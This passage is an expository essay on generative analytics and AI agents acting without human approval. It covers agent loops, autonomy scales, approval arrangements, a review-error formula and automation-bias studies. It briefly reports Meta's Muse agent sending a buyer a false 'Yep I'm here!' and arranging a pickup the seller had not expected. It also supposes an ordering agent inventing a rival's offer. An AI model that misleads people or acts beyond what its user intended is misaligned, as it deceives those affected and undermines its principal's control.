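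Asking a model to check its own work is of limited help. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its probabilities are a poor filter because they caused the error in the first place. Asking the same question several times can reveal more, because different answers to a question with only one right answer are good evidence of guessing, even if the user doesn't know the right answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek-V3 model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

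### Predictability and consistency

Feuerriegel and colleagues also count incorrect and hard-to-verify output among the main limits of generative AI. Storey, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue more broadly that generative systems are harder to predict than earlier AI. They describe traditional AI as decision models that connect inputs to outputs fairly directly, like a calculator, usually within a bounded set of possible outputs. A generative system with a temperature above zero can produce potentially unlimited outputs from similar inputs. They consider it nearly impossible to foresee every connection such a system might make, because it has so many parameters and so much training data.

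This argument combines two separate things, randomness and complexity. The shop can largely remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. The same prompt should then give the same email, apart from small differences that can arise from how the hardware does arithmetic. But the complexity remains, so the manager still couldn't say what the email would be without running the model, and a small change to the prompt might change it completely.

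Complexity isn't unique to generative systems either. A large neural network that classifies loan applicants can be just as hard to understand. It is more predictable because it can only return "credit" or "no credit", so the bank can plan for both. The strongest part of Storey and colleagues' argument is therefore the contrast between bounded and unbounded output.

Variation is also harmless in many cases. Ten emails can be worded differently and all be good if each asks for 67 units before Monday. Variation becomes a fault when the question has one right answer and the model only sometimes gives it.

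In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this fault in 18 models, using 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions came in families of four close variants. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. They passed every family when one success in four tries was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try.

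The stricter score is bound to be lower because it requires 16 correct answers in a row. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes independently, it would pass only about 61% of families. The measured 85.8% is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions. This is mildly encouraging for anyone checking the output, because some of the questions where models tend to fail can be found. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text.

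These percentages aren't everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in May or June 2026. Models have improved since, and Google's announcement of the exam, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports significant progress over the previous six months. The exam also includes only questions with objectively gradable text answers, so it shows how often models are inconsistent when the right answer is known but provides little evidence about the quality of emails.

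Results for AI agents are less encouraging. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which covers airline customer service and general research tasks, found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little, and barely improved on open-ended tasks. Some models were sensitive to superficial rewording of their instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

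The two sets of results are compatible because each question in Google's exam needs only one short answer, whereas an agent makes a series of choices, and each can differ between runs. In the shop, the ordering formula returns 67 every time the manager runs it. But the email and the steps the agent takes to send it need repeated testing, since one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good.

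### Where the computations overlap

A language model writes text by repeated prediction. At each step, it computes the probability of each possible next token given the earlier ones, which has the form p(y|x). The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same model can therefore also do the older kinds of analytics. In an example from Feuerriegel and colleagues, a user enters "The movie was superb. Sentiment:" and the program picks whichever of "positive" and "negative" is more probable, which makes the model a classifier with two possible outputs. It could forecast demand in much the same way if the program accepted only a number.

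Everyday terms obscure these differences. Timpone and Yang (2025) note in *AI, Humans, and Data Science* that a researcher who asks for a "predictive model" might mean a forecast, a recommender system or even a language model, which suit very different tasks.

Generation and optimisation overlap too. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT have people rank several outputs, then adjust the model so that its outputs rank higher. The finished chatbot therefore samples from a distribution that optimisation has changed. It can also use other software for calculations. Van der Aalst, who says the boundaries between types of AI are not crisp, describes ChatGPT working out the distance from Amsterdam to Rome to Brisbane by looking up the locations and computing the two distances. The shop's model could likewise generate a short program for the newsvendor rule and run it, so that the target it reports,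 157, comes from an optimisation. Timpone and Yang would call such a system agentic, because it runs the code as well as writing it.

It is more useful to distinguish generation from prediction and optimisation by the outputs a system can return in a particular use than by its mechanism. A language model that can return only "positive" or "negative" raises the same checking problems as a classifier. When the same model writes freely to a supplier, it raises the checking problems of open-ended generation.

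Free-form output can be easy to check when a good test exists. The manager can run the generated ordering program on cases whose answers she already knows. In mathematics, software can check a formal proof line by line, however long it is. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress, made with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People still have to confirm that the test matches the purpose, because a valid proof can prove the wrong statement and a program that passes every test can still contain the wrong cost for an unsold unit.

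### What counts as new

Feuerriegel and colleagues define generative AI as producing "seemingly new" content, and "seemingly" is a sensible qualification. In the weakest sense, output is new if it doesn't appear in the training data. There are 10²³⁵ possible 50-token messages, so almost any email of that length that the model doesn't copy will meet this test, as will a random string of tokens. Output that meets it can still be unoriginal. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that a model might draw a logo very like that of Adidas without ever having seen it.

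A stronger meaning of "new" is that the output combines existing material in a useful way that nobody had tried. Storey and colleagues see the novelty of generative AI this way, as new connections and transformations of the data. They also wrote in early 2025 that generating new text differed significantly from creating new ideas. That difference is real, but it no longer separates machines from people as clearly as they suggested, because an AI system's verified progress on an open mathematical problem is a new result by any ordinary standard, even when people helped.

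A model that only repeats error-free training text makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it can't write the shop's email. They cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study an idealised version of the problem, in which an algorithm normally succeeds only if it eventually stops making errors. They prove that allowing errors to continue forever, even so rarely that their long-run rate is zero, makes it possible to generate some otherwise impossible collections of languages. These results concern abstract sets of strings and don't predict any product's error rate, but they support the idea that there can be a trade-off between range and accuracy.

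A system counts as generative if it composes its output for the occasion instead of selecting it from a prepared list. This excludes the older question-answering programs that Storey and colleagues describe, which matched keywords in a question to stored answers. Requiring the output to be original is probably too strict a test for sorting kinds of analytics.

A template falls between generating content and predicting or optimising. Suppose the shop's software fills in the blanks in "Please deliver __ units by __". With 501 possible quantities and seven days of the week, it can produce 3,507 messages. Some of them will never have been sent before, but the manager can approve the wording once and have software check every combination. The emails can't respond to the supplier's last reply, but none of them can mention a rival's offer that doesn't exist.

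## How an output becomes an action without a human decision

Whether an output takes effect without a human decision depends mostly on the software around the model and the permissions people have given it, and much less on how the model computed the output. For example, a manager who approves an email template once and then lets software send the emails no longer decides whether to send each email. Software can also place orders or send newly written messages without a person deciding on each one.

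### The agent's loop

A language model produces only text. To buy stock, it needs an ordinary program that runs it, reads its output and carries out any instructions found there. The model and the program together make up an AI agent. In the shop, one pass through the loop could go as follows:

1. The manager sets a goal: "Get us enough stock for next week."
2. The program assembles the context, which is everything the model receives as input. It contains the goal, the recommendation of 67 units, the supplier's details and a list of tools, such as one for sending email and one for placing orders.
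3. The model generates a tool call. It produces this text one token at a time, as it would an email, but in a fixed format: `place_order(quantity=67, deliver_by="Monday")`.
4. The program recognises the format, checks that the quantity is a number and submits the order through the shop's purchasing account.
5. The supplier's system returns a result, perhaps that delivery before Monday costs an extra 40.
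6. The program adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The next output might accept the charge, ask the supplier for a discount or put the question to the manager. The loop ends when the model produces an output with no tool call in it.

The order is a line of text that changes nothing outside the shop until the program submits it, and the program could as easily save it as send it. A developer can require approval by adding one condition, so that when the output calls the ordering tool, the program shows the order to the manager and waits. Without that condition, the program submits the order immediately.

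The manager could also decide at other points. She could set a narrower goal, withhold the purchasing account from the model, ask for a plan and approve it before the first tool call, or read the supplier's reply and cancel the order in time. In the shop, she connected the model to the accounts and did none of these, so nobody considered the order for 67 units between the forecast and the invoice.

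The extra charge of 40 shows how a loop differs from a single automatic step. The program that sends the supplier a number every Sunday then stops, whereas an agent's loop uses the supplier's reply to make a new choice. Paying is sensible if the alternative is no delivery, because the shop would then be about 50 units short at a cost of 4 each. But the manager might have preferred free delivery on Tuesday, and she didn't know the question would come up when she set the goal.

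### Approving, authorising and watching

When each output needs approval, the manager sees the order for 67 units and either confirms it or changes it to 72. Under a standing authorisation, she approves a class of actions in advance, such as any order of up to 100 units from the usual supplier. The order for 67 then goes out without her review, but the festival order for 107 exceeds the limit and still needs her approval.

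A standing authorisation can allow actions the manager did not intend if it describes the permitted class poorly. For example, if it limits each order to 100 units, two orders of 60 in the same week would both pass, although they total 120. The manager would also need a weekly limit, and she may not realise this until the second delivery arrives.

She might instead watch a live list of the agent's actions, with a button that stops the agent. The order goes out unless she notices a problem and presses the button in time. Some systems hold each order for a set time, such as ten minutes, which gives her a real chance to veto it. The order still goes out if she is away from her screen.

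These arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An order waits if she must approve each one, but goes ahead if she has authorised it in advance or is only watching.

People don't always know which arrangement they have chosen. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which describes Robb's screenshots, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account.

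Robb at first said he had never approved the arrangement. Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026), a Czech account of the case, reports that when he went through the records with Meta's staff, he found that Muse had offered him a choice between one-off and permanent permission to message buyers, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included the pickup address, which he had typed in himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted a particular offer. Meta said it had found no breach of the privacy rules he had set, and Robb said the company had promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

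The permission applied to a whole tool, while Robb was thinking about how important the action was. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes the permission as a standing message setting. Sending a message can mean answering a question about the keyboard's colour or agreeing to sell it tonight, and a permission for the whole tool allows both unless the software distinguishes between them.

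### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

Engineers were describing degrees of automation long before AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the idea by dividing a task into four functions and arguing that designers can automate each to a different degree.

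| Function | In the shop | Kinds of analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The till records each sale | None; this supplies the data |
| Analysing information | Software reports sales, helps to explain the odd week and forecasts demand of 140 | Descriptive, diagnostic and predictive |
| Selecting a decision | Software computes an order of 67 | Prescriptive |
| Carrying out the decision | The order reaches the supplier | None of the established four |

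The ten levels best fit selecting a decision and carrying it out. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 8 it informs her only if she asks. At level 10 it decides everything and acts without involving people. Software that only displays the recommended 67 is at level 4. The agent in the shop is at level 8 or above, because the manager learned about the order from the supplier's invoice.

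The established kinds of analytics therefore correspond roughly to functions, and their names do not indicate levels. Prescriptive software takes over part of the selection when it reduces 501 possible quantities to one. Whether it takes over the rest depends on what happens to the recommendation.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation deliberately. They recommended first considering the effects on people, including their workload and awareness of the situation, and then the system's reliability and the harm bad outcomes could cause. A designer could automate data collection and analysis almost completely and still leave a decision that could cause serious harm to a person.

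Creating content has no row of its own in the table because it can serve several functions. The shop's language model could summarize last week's sales as part of the analysis, or draft three possible orders for the manager to choose from. The email to the supplier helps carry out a decision already made. Acting without approval, by contrast, means a high level of automation in the last two functions. The Sunday program and the language model have the same profile in this framework, although only one of them wrote an email.

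### Scales for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What this could mean in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager handles the order and asks for help with the email |
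| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent divide the work, and she can take over its part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and places the order, and asks which supplier she prefers |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks her only for a missing password or for consent to actions on a list, such as orders above 100 units |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

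Their central claim is that a developer chooses the level. To show this, they take one agent, keep its model and tools the same at all five levels, and ask it each time to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. At level 4, the agent picks its own sources and datasets, and asks the user to provide passwords and confirm the report's format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. Developers may be tempted to choose higher levels for more capable models, but a very capable agent can still ask before every action.

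Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent with few tools has low agency. If it can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, its autonomy is still high. An agent that has a browser, an email account and a credit card but constantly consults its user has high agency and low autonomy. The Sunday program resembles the calculator agent because it can do only one thing and does it without asking.

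The "approver" level can suggest that people approve more than they do. If the shop's agent makes 40 tool calls and the manager has to approve one of them, the other 39 take effect without her approval. An agent can therefore act without a human decision below level 5. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may well be right if full autonomy means that no user can be involved, but agents could still take most of their individual actions without approval.

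The user in this scale may also be another AI system. If one agent asks a second agent to approve a purchase, the first is still at level 4, even though no person approved the purchase. Knowing whether a human decided therefore requires knowing who the approver was.

Measuring the levels is harder than defining them. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks without help and classing it as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, the testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. This measures how much help an agent needs, which depends partly on its ability. An agent built to run alone but bad at its job would fail the first round and receive a lower level, even though its bad orders would still go out unapproved in actual use.

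*INSYTE* (2025), a framework by Porter, Calinescu, Lim and others, separates two things that the "observer" role combines. "Independence from intervention" concerns how often a person has to step in for the system to work. At level 0 the system needs continuous human intervention, and at level 5 it needs none in any situation it was meant for. "Independence from oversight" concerns how often people check on the system. At level 0 they monitor it continuously, at 3 they assess each completed job, at 4 they audit it regularly afterwards, and at 5 they look at the records only after something has gone wrong.

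The two scores can differ widely. Porter and colleagues mention systems that need little intervention but legally require frequent human monitoring. The shop's Sunday program scores 5 for independence from intervention if it never needs help. It scores 4 for oversight if the manager audits its orders every month, and 5 if she opens the file only after the shelf has been empty. She doesn't approve orders in either case, but a monthly audit would catch a wrong cost setting much sooner.

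INSYTE has six other dimensions, including the range of tasks and outputs a system can handle, so it scores what a system can produce separately from how independently it runs. In a small trial, all nine participants in the final round could apply both independence scales with no more than "some effort". Shneiderman (2020) had similarly argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that automation and human control are separate design dimensions, and that a good system can have a lot of both. For example, ordering software could do all the arithmetic while respecting limits the manager set and letting her cancel any order.

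### How much agents do unapproved

Two consumer products released in autumn 2026 can do most of what the shop's agent did. Meta's Muse can shop, fill in forms and send emails. OpenAI's Dots are agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and use whatever accounts the user connects. Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta’s Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also testing specialist Dots that have their own credentials and work for organisations in areas such as procurement and invoice processing.

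Both companies say these products ask for permission. Meta said that its small-business version needs approval before it publishes, sends or spends, according to Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse* (2026). Dots do background research with read-only access, and users can require approval for specific actions. But Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that Muse by default asks about only some actions, and Robb's experience shows how one tap can replace approval with a standing authorisation, so the approval a company promises may be only the initial arrangement.

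It also matters what a system does when the user doesn't reply. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, places the OpenAI product between levels 2 and 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues. The agent can ask the user for feedback, but in some cases it goes ahead if none arrives. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that the agent asks before making purchases or sending emails. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs while the journalist Geoffrey Fowler was trying it out.

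Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much people let Claude Code, the company's programming agent, do without asking. At the time, it asked before each action by default. New users had turned on automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable, since people who approve every action have less reason to interrupt. But an interruption can come after several actions have already taken effect, and experienced users didn't interrupt most turns at all. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds,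 so there was often little to watch, though the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

The same study covered 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's programming interface. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, which leaves roughly 270,000 with no visible human involvement. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The study's example is emailing a customer, so the shop's email to its supplier would presumably count.

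These figures are estimates, because Claude classified the calls and the researchers couldn't see whether a person reviewed the results later in a customer's own system. Being "involved in some way" is a much weaker condition than approving each output. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a person can often undo a bad change, so the low share of irreversible actions may not hold for purchasing.

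After that study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most individual and team plans would, by default, no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In October the company said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

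Many users were already doing something similar. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. It also found that 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. With these settings, a person still chooses the mode in which the agent runs but doesn't decide on individual commands.

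### Whether creating and acting form one category

The fullest definition of generative analytics requires a system both to create content and to act without a human decision. Systems that do only one of these are easy to find, which weakens the case for treating the two properties as one category.

| | A person approves each output | The output takes effect without approval |
|---|---|---|
| The system calculates or selects | A prescriptive system shows the manager an order of 67 units | A bank's software refuses credit; a trading program sells shares |
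| The system creates new content | A drafting assistant leaves an email to the supplier in a folder | A purchasing agent writes to the supplier and places the order |

The bank's software only has to compare a score with a cut-off, and the applicant receives the refusal without anyone at the bank considering the case. A trading program may simply sell a share when its price falls below a set level. Both can do serious harm even though they create no new content.

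The credit example also makes it hard to define a new kind of analytics by action without human approval. In 2017 the research firm Forrester defined prescriptive analytics as improving decisions "made by humans or by decision logic embedded in applications". One of its examples is an application that approves loans using a credit-risk estimate from a predictive model. Forrester says it doesn't matter whether the decision logic belongs to a person or a program. By this definition, the Sunday program is ordinary prescriptive analytics.

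A defender of the new category could fairly object that Forrester's definition is unusually broad, since it uses "prescriptive" as an umbrella term and includes descriptive reports and predictive models among the technologies that serve it. But if the textbook account of prescriptive analytics requires a human decision, the loan software's automatic refusals fall outside it and still create no content, so they would need a different category, such as Davenport's "automated analytics".

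The best argument for keeping the properties together is that releasing content is itself an act. A message can make a promise, accept an offer or mislead someone. A chatbot's reply, like that of Downes's artificial teacher, takes effect almost as soon as it exists. The software kept Robb's buyer standing outside for another eleven minutes just by sending him the message "Yep I'm here!"

This is right about releasing content, but creating it is a separate step, as the email in the drafts folder shows. A message also doesn't have to be new to count as an act. "Yep I'm here!" seems to have been a stock reply, because Muse later suggested changing the automatic replies so that they would no longer say Robb was home without checking. A simple autoresponder could have misled the buyer in the same way.

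A tool call is generated text, so a system that can compose text freely can also compose actions that nobody listed in advance. The Sunday program can only order between 0 and 500 units, and the manager can check all 501 possible orders beforehand. The agent could ask for a discount, agree to a surcharge, promise a larger order next month or invent a rival's offer, and she can't check all of these in advance. She therefore commits herself to much more when she tells the agent to "go ahead without asking me" than when she tells the program the same thing.

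But this range of actions depends on the agent's tools as well as on its model, which is why Feng and colleagues' distinction between agency and autonomy is useful. If the agent's only tool is an order form that accepts a quantity from 0 to 500, it can affect the supplier no more than the Sunday program can, however inventive the text it generates. Creating content, having powerful tools and acting without approval are separate features, and each makes the others more consequential.

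The combination in the lower right of the table therefore deserves attention and perhaps a name, but a single label is a poor guide to what to change. If the manager worries about invented claims in emails, she can replace free writing with a template and leave the orders automatic. If she worries about unwanted purchases, she can require approval for orders and still let the agent write drafts freely. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue more generally that fixed categories are no longer enough for governing AI agents. They would track dimensions such as who has the authority to decide and how independently the process runs. The shop would then record, for each tool, how freely the agent can compose its output and who has to approve it.

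### Whether the person who set the goal has already decided

The manager typed "Get us enough stock for next week" and connected the purchasing account. One could argue that she made the decision then and the agent only carried it out, as a bank carries out a standing order to pay the rent.

For the Sunday program this argument is convincing. The manager chose the costs of 4 and 1 and accepted the forecast, which together give a target of 157 units. That target settles the order for every stock level in advance, and she could have listed the orders by hand, such as 67 units if she has 90 or 37 if she has 120. But choosing a rule is different from deciding a particular case. If she had looked at the order in the week of the street festival, she would have raised it to 107.

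The agent's goal determines much less. It leaves open whether to pay an extra 40 for delivery and what to tell the supplier about other offers. Several incompatible actions would all count as getting enough stock, and the manager chose none of them. She permitted the surcharge without considering it, so she didn't decide on it. Robb likewise permitted his agent's messages but had never considered the offer it accepted.

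Approving a plan falls in between. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve individual actions. Most individual actions are routine, and some people were probably clicking without reading, but the difference suggests that users make many of their decisions at the planning stage. If the shop's agent had proposed ordering 67 units from the usual supplier and the manager had agreed, she would have decided on the order without seeing the tool call, but not on a surcharge that the plan didn't mention.

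Some systems let software choose even the goal. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (Rossiello and Subramanian, 2026) describes an IBM design in which agents propose questions about a stream of data, write code to answer them, check the code and build a dashboard. Given 74,880 records of events in New York City's parks, the system proposed looking for seasonal patterns and gave that question a priority of 9. People can review the questions before the code runs, or the code before anyone uses it. If they don't, the only human decision is to supply the data and switch the system on. A person still has to read the dashboard and act on it before any park changes its programme. People therefore settle almost nothing in advance but keep the final decision, which is the reverse of what the manager with the Sunday program does.

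The phrase "without a human decision" is useful only if it refers to a decision on the particular output. Someone always switches the system on, so if setting a goal counted as deciding on every result, the phrase would never apply. Under the narrower meaning, it applies to both the Sunday program and the agent, so it also helps to ask how much their earlier instructions settled. People can change how much is settled by adding instructions. After the missed pickup, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any other pickup. This returned that decision to him and left the rest of the conversation with buyers to the agent.

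## What a human decision catches and misses

Robb's new instruction after the missed pickup put a person back between the agent's output and its effect. That person can do more than notice mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent now has to show the manager every order and email before sending it.

She may detect an error, such as an order for 670 units instead of 67, or a sentence about a nonexistent offer from a rival. She may also know something the system doesn't, such as the date of the street festival. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a similar division of knowledge in three experiments that AI agents ran with a person. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Between 8% and 18% of all corrections came from the person catching errors in the agents' work.

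The manager can also refuse without being able to say what is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised AI agents on websites with manipulative designs and often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. They avoided some manipulations they had not identified, but left tasks unfinished.

Even a manager who approves everything delays the order. During the delay she may hear about the festival, but if it lasts too long the shop will miss the Monday delivery. Her approval also lets the supplier hold someone accountable for the email, though that accountability is worth little if she had no real chance to stop the email from being sent.

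### A simple model of review

Most arguments for review rest on error detection, and a short formula shows how much it can achieve. Suppose a system produces N outputs, a fraction e of them would cause harm if acted on, and a reviewer catches a fraction d of those. Then

harmful actions = N × e × (1 − d)

If a system produces 10,000 outputs and 2% are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors prevents 140 harmful actions and misses 60. Without review, all 200 errors would take effect. If the detection rate falls to 20%, the reviewer still reads all 10,000 outputs but prevents only 40 harmful actions and misses 160.

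A better system without review can match a worse one with it. If the better system's error rate is e′, the two cause the same number of harmful actions when

e′ = e × (1 − d)

In the example this is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%, so an unreviewed system matches a reviewed one once its harmful outputs fall to 6 in 1,000. If reviewers catch only 20% of harmful outputs, the threshold is 1.6%, and a modest improvement in the system would achieve as much as human review.

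The shop may still have reason to keep reviewing once errors fall below 0.6%. A reviewer who still caught 70% of the better system's errors would cut 60 harmful actions to 18. In this model, review helps whenever d is above zero, so the only reasons to stop would be its cost or reviewers paying less attention as errors become rarer.

Generative analytics creates free-form content, which affects e and d because open-ended output can go wrong in more ways and is harder to check. It also acts without approval, which changes the formula only by removing the factor (1 − d).

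The formula gives every error the same weight, so the overall detection rate is a poor guide to which reviewer the shop should hire. Suppose that of the 200 errors, 190 would cost the shop 10 each and the other 10 would cost 10,000 each, a total of 101,900. A reviewer who catches 20% of the small errors and 90% of the large ones detects only 47 errors but reduces the damage to 11,520. A reviewer who catches 90% of the small errors and 20% of the large ones detects 173 but leaves damage of 80,190.

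The formula also leaves out good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, a reviewer of the 10,000 outputs would stop 88 errors and 980 good outputs. Even ignoring the reviewer's time, the review would be worthwhile only if letting an error through did at least 11 times as much harm as losing a good output.

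The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the system. If sales fell one week because the shelf was empty, and both the system and the manager take this for low demand, the manager will approve an order that is too small, however carefully she reads it.

### Automation bias before language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite having contrary information, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. A manager who knows about the festival and still confirms 67 units makes an error of commission. If the software raises no alert about a product that is running out,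 and she overlooks it as a result, she makes an error of omission.

In 2010 Parasuraman, who had helped develop the four-function model of automation, and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot to think about. If they are right, telling a busy reviewer to be careful won't achieve much.

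An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail, shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was fictitious, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time. But the initial run of correct suggestions is realistic, because any system good enough to use will usually be right, which gives its reviewers reason to trust it.

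In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in average performance with Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

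The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks. People alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

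Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They reached much the same result from 420 papers, almost all of them different from those in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Still, it does not support the idea that people can correct generative AI more easily than older kinds.

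These comparisons measure performance only on the task the experimenters set, so they can't measure the value of a manager knowing about a festival unless the experiment includes one.

### Professionals with faulty advice

Recent medical trials come closer to measuring d, because researchers deliberately put errors into a language model's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference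 of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial compared physicians who received bad advice with physicians who received good advice, so some of the gap between them comes from the help that good advice gave. The trial doesn't show that the physicians who received bad advice would have done better with none.

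In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded 46 physicians' own answers to dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change theirs. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, and physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may simply have been harder. But the physicians were checking the system's answer against evidence the system had selected, which is a weak test.

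Outside information about a model's reliability seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the judgements of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Because the group saw both cues together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

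Other medical studies are more favourable to the reviewer:

- *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of them, and the study counted only 12 in which a pathologist was harmed by adopting the error. The pathologists could examine the tissue for themselves.
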